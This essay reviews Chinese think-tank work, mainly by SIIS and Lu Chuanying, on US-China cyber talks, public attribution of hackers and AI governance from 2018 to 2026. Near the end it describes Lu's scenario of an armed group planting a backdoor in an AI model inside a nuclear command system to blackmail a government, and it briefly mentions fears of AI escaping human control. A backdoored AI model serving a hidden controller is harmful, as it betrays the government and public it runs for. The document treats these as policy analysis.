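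Verification is the most serious problem with the NC3 pledge. Lu told the South China Morning Post that a legal ban on cyberattacks against each other's nuclear systems would be the best solution, but that it would be nearly impossible to trace an intruder and therefore to check whether either country was complying. His coauthor Lyu Jinghua, then a visiting scholar at Carnegie, suggested using existing channels, such as the defense ministry hotline.

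These disputes stemmed from a disagreement about whether trust or concrete action should come first. Chinese officials held that the two countries must establish trust before they could settle specific problems. They saw requests for information about capabilities as another form of spying when they came from a government whose intentions they distrusted. American officials thought that trust would come from concrete actions, often acts of self-restraint. They wanted China to admit that it had offensive cyber capabilities and explain its doctrine. China wanted the United States to acknowledge its own superiority and the threat that American cyber strategy could pose to China's ability to retaliate.

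Each side could cite past dealings as grounds for distrust. China abandoned a cyber working group after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014. *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Brookings paper by a Chinese arms control expert, gives an older example from the 1990s, when China showed American scientists its nuclear test site and Washington then withdrew its offer of a return visit to Nevada. The Americans believed China later broke the 2015 agreement on commercial espionage it had signed.

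Demanding trust first also helps China tactically, because it is the weaker nuclear power and secrecy about its forces helps to offset American advantages. Some participants thought this could backfire if it emboldened the stronger side to overreact in a conflict. The teams suggested that each government begin with internal reviews and exercises, then brief its leaders, and only then open a cautious dialogue. That would let each government act before it trusted the other, which is closer to the American position.

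### For and against naming hackers

**Public attribution** is a government's open accusation that a named state or group carried out a cyber operation. The 2022 collection grew out of more than six months of video discussions. The Hewlett Foundation supported the American side, and the Hong Kong foundation supported the Chinese side. The six essays express only their authors' views. Perkovich and Lu wrote the conclusion, which the participants found broadly acceptable, though they did not negotiate every word.

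Jon Bateman of Carnegie set out the American case in the collection by Levite and colleagues. Officials usually say they accuse foreign governments to deter them, but he identified several other purposes. An accusation can disrupt the careers and travel of individual hackers, help potential victims defend themselves, rally allies, promote norms and satisfy voters who want a response. Accusations also often come with sanctions or criminal charges, and American law requires the government to name the targets of both.

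Bateman considered the policy's deterrent value an open question. Critics in Washington point out that state-sponsored attacks have grown in number and severity, while defenders reply that the United States has not suffered a catastrophic one. He said that any good intelligence on foreign governments' reactions is not public.

He was more confident about the accuracy of US government attributions because he had found none that later proved wrong. He added that leaks and private security companies make deliberate falsehoods risky. However, he found that the Trump administration had misrepresented Chinese rhetoric as an attempt to defeat the president in 2020, contrary to the judgment of intelligence analysts. This finding gives some support to Lu's complaint, in his own essay, that American warnings about Chinese election interference had unfairly damaged China's reputation.

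Yang made the most careful case against current practice, objecting to accusations without adequate evidence or a sound legal argument, but not to public attribution itself. International courts have used two tests for when a state is responsible for a private group's conduct. One requires the state to have had effective control of the conduct, and the other, which is easier to meet, requires overall control of the group. Yang argued that the looser test applies only to organized bodies such as militias, so it would not cover most hackers. He also said that a state that fails to stop hackers on its territory may be guilty of negligence, but not of the attack itself.

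He proposed that governments consult the accused state privately, within a time limit, before going public. After that, they should normally provide "clear and convincing" evidence that others can check. In the conclusion, the American reply is that no country would give up its best intelligence sources to prove an accusation. Both positions are reasonable, and they conflict most when the evidence comes from spying inside the accused country.

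Lu's essay gives reason to doubt that better evidence would settle disputes. He conceded that a government would probably deny involvement if its intelligence agency were accused, however compelling the proof, and that some governments deny an operation but quietly stop it. If so, evidence matters mainly for persuading other countries, and an accusation may work even when the accused government rejects it. He wanted a body within the UN framework, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to handle attribution. The conclusion expresses more doubt about any formal mechanism, because states will not reveal their sources to one.

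Xu argued that public attribution provokes retaliation and that governments should improve their defenses instead. But the essay's evidence for retaliation is thin and is itself a form of attribution. Xu inferred from the timing of events that Russia may have hacked American agencies, and that ransomware gangs later attacked American companies, in response to US operations.

The essays also give two explanations for the 2015 Obama-Xi agreement. Xu credited direct diplomacy between the leaders, while Bateman reported that many American analysts credited a combination of accusations, indictments and threatened sanctions. The explanations are compatible, because pressure may have made Beijing willing to negotiate and diplomacy may have produced the terms. But if pressure was necessary, quiet talks alone would not have worked.

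Levite and June Lee explained why governments are inconsistent about making accusations public. Investigators must first decide whether an anomaly was deliberate, what its purpose was, who was behind it and how serious it was. Politicians then weigh the secrets an accusation would expose, the risk of retaliation and the responses available. Levite and Lee concluded that China would find it hard to persuade governments to stop making accusations unless it offered a credible alternative.

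### A lesson from the sea

In his essay for Levite and colleagues, Scott Collard, a US Navy officer, proposed channels for cyber incidents similar to those created by the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1960s, the two countries' ships and aircraft had harassed one another, sometimes with fatal collisions. The agreement prohibited dangerous maneuvers, required notice of hazardous activities, let attachés handle complaints and provided for annual reviews. Private consultation reduced the pressure on both governments to respond in public.

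The comparison works best for procedure. Navies usually know whose ship they have nearly hit, and both crews want to avoid a collision, but hackers conceal who they are, and the government that sent them usually wants the operation to continue. Collard acknowledged that cyberspace has more kinds of actors and less settled law, and he wanted global institutions and courts to enforce the new channels. That would be a much larger undertaking than the agreement he used as a model, which relied on direct contact between two governments.

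The conclusion uses a similar idea of private complaints. Its seven recommendations are:

- an accusing government should state which law, norm, agreement or national interest the other side has violated;
- governments and companies should improve their ability to trace attacks;
- Washington and Beijing should hold regular talks, and American officials should avoid moralizing about kinds of spying that their own country practices;
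- the two countries should define responsible methods for cyber operations, so that tools do not spread or leave openings for criminals;
- an accuser should first complain privately if the suspected state agrees to investigate and report back, and should go public if that fails;
- governments should discuss what happens to a state that retaliates on an unproven allegation;
- the two countries should set up an international mechanism against ransomware, a proposal that Lu repeated that September.

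The private complaint procedure is the best of these because it would give China a chance to act without public humiliation and let the United States keep the right to speak out if nothing changed. But Perkovich and Lu recognized that Washington was unlikely to hold back without credible assurances that Beijing would act on the complaints.

### After 2022

Neither government is known to have adopted the main proposals of either study. They have announced no pledge to keep out of each other's NC3, no agreed procedure for private complaints and no joint mechanism against ransomware. The two governments held official arms control talks in November 2023, but Beijing suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. SIIS and Carnegie do not appear to have published a third joint study on cyberspace.

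Unofficial academic talks on strategic stability resumed after the pandemic, according to the Brookings essay, which was written after the United States announced its Golden Dome missile defense project in 2025. The essay describes the two countries' exchanges on cyber risks to nuclear command as constructive, but does not credit the SIIS-Carnegie project with any particular result.

China moved toward the American practice of public attribution. In his 2022 essay, Lu wrote that Beijing had never done this, except when it joined the criticism of American surveillance after the Snowden disclosures. That September, China's national computer virus center and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking a university in Xi'an. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games. That October,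 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into China's national time service.

The collection by Levite and colleagues helps explain the change. According to its conclusion, Chinese experts attributed their country's restraint partly to its weaker ability to trace attacks. The restraint faded as that ability improved, which suggests that Beijing had objected less to public accusations in principle than to the fact that only the other side could make them.

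The US government did not cut back either. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals, including two police officers, over hacking. That August, American agencies and partners in 12 other countries linked three Chinese technology companies to a hacking campaign against telecommunications networks around the world.

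## From cyberspace to AI governance, 2018 to 2026

Lu Chuanying was writing about artificial intelligence before SIIS opened its cyber center in December 2018. In mid-2018 he and John Mallery, a researcher at MIT, published an article on the global governance of AI in the Chinese journal 国际观察. The symposium that SIIS held with UNICRI that December was also about AI. Cyber work led to AI work only in that Lu had specialized in cyberspace first. The center covered both subjects from the start, though SIIS's longest study of AI rules came only in 2023.

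Lu's 2018 article borrowed the theory of regime complexes from work on cyberspace governance. The theory deals with subjects that several overlapping institutions govern and none controls. The American political scientist Joseph Nye had described cyberspace in much the same way, and Lu was still citing him in 2025. On this view, each problem needs its own mechanism, led by different parties.

### A third strategic technology

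Lu explained the connection between cyber technology and AI in *人工智能：一项战略性技术的应用及治理* ("Artificial Intelligence: The Application and Governance of a Strategic Technology"), an essay he wrote no earlier than September 2023. He took from Henry Kissinger the idea that only three technologies are truly strategic: nuclear weapons, cyber technology and AI. Nuclear weapons qualify because of their destructive power, and cyber technology because it is part of every information system and always open to attack. Lu argued that AI has the properties of both.

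He sorted its dangers into four dilemmas. The first is survival, since an AI that surpasses people in cognition and makes its own decisions might escape their control. The second is security, because states compete for a technology with military uses, and autonomous weapons can mistake civilians for combatants. The third is uneven development, because AI concentrates resources in the platform companies that already hold the data and computing power. Lu also cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI could affect about 44 percent of the workforce within a few years. The fourth is governance. Criminals use AI for cyberattacks and fraud, and the law has not yet settled questions such as who is liable when a driverless car crashes.

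Lu was skeptical about the first dilemma. He attributed the fear of extinction partly to science fiction and partly to the difficulty of understanding the technology, though he granted that opaque algorithms and false outputs add to it. Explaining the fear this way doesn't show that it is unfounded, and the opacity he mentioned is one reason engineers cannot rule the danger out.

He opposed halting AI development and wanted the state to back AI as a strategic priority, supervise its safety more closely and invest more in governance at home and abroad. The safety measures included interpretability research, technical standards and monitoring of systems in use. He also wrote that the United States had absolute dominance in algorithms, computing power and data, which helps explain why a Chinese strategist would not want to slow down.

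### The 2023 report on AI rules

*International Rules of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) is SIIS's fullest treatment of AI governance. The Chinese edition, *建构人工智能发展的国际规则*, is dated October 2023 on its cover. Lu was secretary-general of the cyber center, and two of the other six authors were interns there. Three more came from other parts of SIIS, including Feng Shuai of its Institute for International Strategic and Security Studies. The seventh, Tian Li, directed an internet research institution at Peking University. Lu also held an outside fellowship at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which the report profiles alongside SIIS and the Peking institution. SIIS's president was editor-in-chief, but according to the copyright page, the views are the authors' own.

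The report divides international rulemaking into three parts. The first is the United Nations, where 193 states adopted an ethics recommendation through UNESCO in 2021 and António Guterres has supported an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to the report, such an agency might become the basic structure for future rules. The second part is developed countries, which the report says are trying to "monopolize dominance" over the rules. The United States works through NATO, AUKUS, the Quad and its technology council with the European Union, while Britain and the Netherlands organize summits. The third part is developing countries, which are at a disadvantage because their AI industries are weak and, according to the report, because they lack "motivation and awareness".

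The report treats developed countries inconsistently. It presents a summit on military AI in The Hague in February 2023 as part of a Western bid for control, noting that the hosts did not invite Russia. Some pages later, it cites the same summit as an example of cooperation between major powers, because more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed its statement. The report also claims that Britain's true intention in planning an AI safety summit was to secure joint leadership in future technology with the United States. When Britain held that summit in November 2023, China nonetheless signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration.

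According to the report, international rules cover five domains: ethics, international security, technical safety, technological innovation and social development. The last two are about spreading AI and its benefits, and the report gives them the same standing as the dangers. It calls innovation the "goal and destination" of international rulemaking.

### Technical safety and value alignment

Lu and colleagues want developers to follow three technical safety principles: "scalable supervision", "mechanism interpretability" and a "hazard capability test". All three resemble topics in AI safety research. Interpretability concerns how a system reaches its decisions, and capability tests are used to find dangerous abilities.

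The report changes the meaning of the first term. Safety researchers use a similar term, "scalable oversight", for ways people can check the work of systems more capable than themselves. In the report, the first term means effective supervision of AI throughout its development, use and updating, which is closer to a regulator's job than to a research problem.

The report claims that considerable international work has gone into these three principles, but many of its examples concern other subjects. They include a standard on AI terminology, a telecommunications standard developed by China Telecom and general principles from the OECD. The draft EU AI Act, which sorted systems by risk and required more transparency from generative AI, is more relevant.

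The report also discusses value alignment, the task of making AI act according to human goals, ethical norms and values. It describes this as one of the major challenges in AI safety and calls for governance along the "full chain" from design to use. It says IBM, Google and OpenAI have their own solutions but doesn't describe them. It then quotes the 2023 statement by researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But none of its recommendations to Beijing deals specifically with a system that escapes human control.

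Lu and colleagues also don't explain whose values a system should follow when people disagree, although they recognize that cultural differences make international rules harder to agree on. They could have answered this question in their chapter on "Chinese values," but the values there are mostly policy priorities: orderly development of the technology, responsible AI, and open exchange among countries and institutions.

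Much of the report's material on responsible AI, including its calls for privacy, transparency, fairness and clear accountability, would fit in a European or OECD document. The priority the report gives to development is more distinctive. Although it calls safety a prerequisite for development, it also holds that domestic rules should not sacrifice technological and industrial progress. It recommends balancing the two, but a regulator who may not sacrifice progress has little room to put safety first when they conflict.

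### Four principles for Beijing

The advice to the Chinese government rests on four principles:

- **AI governance by the UN.** China should negotiate rules mainly through the United Nations, support UNESCO's ethics work and help conclude a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026.
- **AI for development.** It should help poorer countries build AI industries, share its experience with smart cities, health care and agriculture, and give these countries a stronger voice in rulemaking.
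- **AI for stability.** It should set up dialogues on AI safety and stability with the United States, Britain and other technological powers to prevent miscalculation.
- **Private-sector application.** It should draw on the knowledge of Chinese technology companies and encourage them to become "the main force in international rulemaking".

The second principle combines solidarity with self-interest. The report describes China as the main representative of developing countries and recommends that Beijing integrate their positions with its own. It also recommends paying particular attention to "potential markets such as Southeast Asia and the Middle East". China can sell AI systems to these countries and still represent them honestly, but the report offers no procedure for issues on which its interests and theirs will diverge, such as dependence on foreign suppliers.

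The fourth principle has a similar weakness. The report argues that large technology companies should help write the rules because they know the risks best, and it acknowledges that the same companies benefit most from the industry. It doesn't discuss how to keep them from writing rules that suit themselves.

China's foreign ministry published its Global AI Governance Initiative the same month. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by MIRI, a Californian nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, quotes an extract. In that extract, the ministry supported talks within the UN framework on "an international institution to govern AI" and wanted to use AI to prevent AI risks. The SIIS report also gives the UN a central role, but it doesn't explicitly recommend that Beijing back a new institution.

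The resemblance is weak evidence that either text influenced the other. The latest events in the SIIS report date from July 2023, so most of it was probably written before the initiative came out. Both could draw on positions Chinese diplomats had already taken, including five principles that China presented to the UN Security Council on 18 July. The Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, also warned there that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to stop it at critical moments. The report repeats the five principles but leaves out his warning.

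### What changed with the subject

Much of the advice resembles SIIS's earlier cyber work. Lu and colleagues list the same forums for AI, from the UN to BRICS, that Lu had recommended for China's data initiative. The stability dialogues they propose are similar to the cyber talks that SIIS's task force recommended to Washington and Beijing in 2021.

Sovereignty, the central idea of Chinese cyber doctrine, is almost absent from the 2023 report. The authors ask countries to respect one another's approaches to governance but do not claim "AI sovereignty". One likely reason is that they feared the United States and its allies would leave China out of AI rulemaking. Cyber sovereignty had served to keep foreign influence out of Chinese networks, but an argument for participation addressed this new fear better than one for non-interference.

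The role proposed for companies grew the most. Lu had given them little part in rulemaking in 2016, but now he and his coauthors wanted them to lead. In 2024, he and Zhang Luyao, one of the two interns, wrote about the role of commercial actors in the militarization of AI for the Journal of Strategy and Decision-Making. The same issue included an article by Feng and two coauthors on competition in global AI governance.

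By 2025 Lu saw the two models of internet governance converging. He argued that developing countries were gradually accepting the multistakeholder model, provided governments kept a reasonable role in it, and that developed countries were giving governments more recognition. He described AI governance as one of several specialized mechanisms emerging within cyberspace governance. States can easily exclude civic groups from the UN's new cyber body, which suggests that the convergence is incomplete.

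### Human control of nuclear weapons

Lu and colleagues said little in 2023 about AI and nuclear weapons. Their passage on the nuclear field is mostly about the IAEA, which was studying civilian uses of AI and running a project with 13 countries on computer security at nuclear facilities. The passage does not discuss AI in nuclear command, although Lu had published the study of cyber threats to NC3 with Carnegie two years earlier.

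In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that SIIS's work contributed. The agreement also differs from the pledge that the SIIS and Carnegie teams had debated, which was to stay out of a rival's NC3. A promise about one's own launch decisions is easier to make because neither government has to describe its network or give up a way of attacking the other's.

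The agreement also covers less. As the two leaders stated it, the military could still use AI to sort warning data or recommend a response, and a commander with minutes to decide might rely heavily on the AI. The agreement does not address intruders, and neither side can easily verify the other's compliance.

Lu wrote about nuclear command again in March 2026, in the opening essay of *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("The Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security"), a collection from Tsinghua's CISS. He warned that an armed group could plant a backdoor in an AI model inside an NC3 system, gain control of some of its parameters and use them to blackmail a government. Lu gave no example of such an attack, and a group would need extraordinary access to carry one out. But his scenario adds a new kind of intruder to those in the Carnegie study, because the backdoor could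 be in the model before the military installed it.

### Lu's work after SIIS

By then Lu had left SIIS. The October 2023 report still listed his SIIS posts, but by 20 November 2024 he was a professor at Tongji University and deputy director of its base for research on cyberspace governance, according to Tongji University (2024). The CISS collection also lists him as a vice dean at Tongji. His CISS profile gives his Tongji professorship first but then describes him as a senior fellow at SIIS, so it doesn't reliably show where he works.

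Tongji scholars helped write the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024), which fifteen institutions launched jointly at that November's World Internet Conference. The fifteen again did not include SIIS, but they did include Fudan, Wuhan University and the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations, all of which had also signed versions of *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*.

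Lu's March 2026 essay is his fullest discussion of cyberattacks that use AI. He argued that open models and commercial services give small groups abilities that once required expertise. These groups can automate attacks that flood a target with traffic, aim them more precisely and launch them without writing code. AI also makes attackers harder to trace, so they have less reason to fear retaliation and can make their operations look like someone else's work. They can work from countries with weak oversight and leave the victims to pay for the damage.

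His proposals were much more detailed than his 2022 ransomware plan. He said governments should test advanced models jointly, share what they learn about risks and recognize one another's evaluations. A binding convention would set minimum standards for reviewing the safety of open-source models and for algorithmic transparency, with regular assessments and money for countries that need help. Governments could then test the standards on high-risk uses under controlled conditions, and adapt a common "value-neutral" safety protocol to local conditions.

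Lu modeled the convention on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty's funding provisions transfer well to AI, since poorer countries needed help with compliance then and would need it again, but its controls on supply do not. The treaty could limit what chemical plants produced, whereas anyone who has downloaded an open model can copy and modify it, and no later rule can recall it. A safety review would therefore have to come before release, and Lu did not say who would conduct it or what would happen if a developer's own government objected.

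The collection followed talks in Munich with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organization. In it, Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, explained that she thought joint work against misuse by non-state groups could become a basis for trust between states, which is also the reasoning behind the ransomware plan. She also worried that Britain and the United States had shifted from AI safety to AI security, because a discussion framed around national security leaves less room for cooperation.

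### SIIS on AI in 2026

SIIS's cyber center now covers "cybersecurity, digital economy, and AI security and governance", according to its page on the SIIS site. The page describes the center as serving the cyberspace administration, Chinese digital companies expanding abroad, and Shanghai's plans to become a hub for science and innovation. The 2021 profile had emphasized national strategy and international mechanisms, so the center now presents itself as more useful to the city and to business. Feng is the only expert listed, which fits with the departure of the scholar who had represented the center abroad, though the list may just be incomplete.

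Feng, by then a deputy director of his institute, was gloomy about progress. In *Global AI Governance Is Being Disrupted by Rapid Technological Iteration* (2026), a summary of his talk at the Shanghai Forum in April, he named three disruptions: fast technical change, growing military threats, and competition between the great powers. Militaries had integrated large language models into command systems and shortened the time between finding a target and striking it. The United States was restricting exports while China developed its own chips, and each was building a separate technological ecosystem.

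His division of governance also differs from the one he helped to develop in 2023, which consisted of the UN, the developed countries and the developing ones. In 2026 the three parts were China, the United States and the European Union, whose systems were advancing in parallel "without substantive convergence", while the UN moved slowly. This finding is awkward for a program that put the UN first, and it contrasts with Lu's account of converging models in cyberspace.

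SIIS's other AI work that spring concerned developing countries. On 25 April it published *The Global South in the Global Governance Initiative* with the University of International Relations and two Fudan institutes, including the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG). Zhao Long of SIIS led the research team, but CGAIG (2026) names Yao Xu and Jiang Tianjiao, both from Fudan, as the contributors to the AI section. The section is therefore better evidence of what SIIS was willing to publish than of what its own AI specialists think.

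The AI section describes developing countries as moving from passively receiving rules to providing practical applications, such as tools for farming, weather forecasting and local languages. In 2023, by contrast, Lu and colleagues told these countries to "quickly awaken". The newer report attributes their difficulties to technological blockades and imported Western rules, and to shortages of computing power, regulators and trained people. It recommends risk rules that leave room for development, shared resources for building capacity, and closer coordination among these countries.

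The discussion at the launch complicated the idea of a common position. CGAIG's *Shanghai Forum 2026 Sub-Forum on "Global AI Governance"* (2026) reports that participants generally agreed that the Global South is highly diverse. Fahmi Islami, an Indonesian consultant, wanted rules suited to each country's conditions and described severe shortages of infrastructure and talent in Indonesia. Jiang mentioned disputes over how to define AI sovereignty. Sovereignty was returning as a concern, this time for countries that depend on foreign technology, which could include Chinese technology.

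On 16 July 2026, the day before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai, 29 countries agreed to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. Lim and Lim (2026) reported in *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum* that Xi called at the conference for fair access to AI and support for developing countries. In the speech quoted by MIRI, he also urged measures to prevent a loss of control over AI, giving official weight to a danger that Lu had partly attributed to science fiction.

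The organization serves the second of the 2023 principles, development, more clearly than the first. Lu and colleagues had wanted the UN to be the main forum and criticized Western governments for agreeing on rules in "small circles" and then promoting them to others. A group of 29 countries is also a small circle compared with the UN. It could avoid the same criticism by admitting any country that wants to join and leaving general rules to the UN, but the slow progress Feng described at the UN gives its members a reason to write their own.
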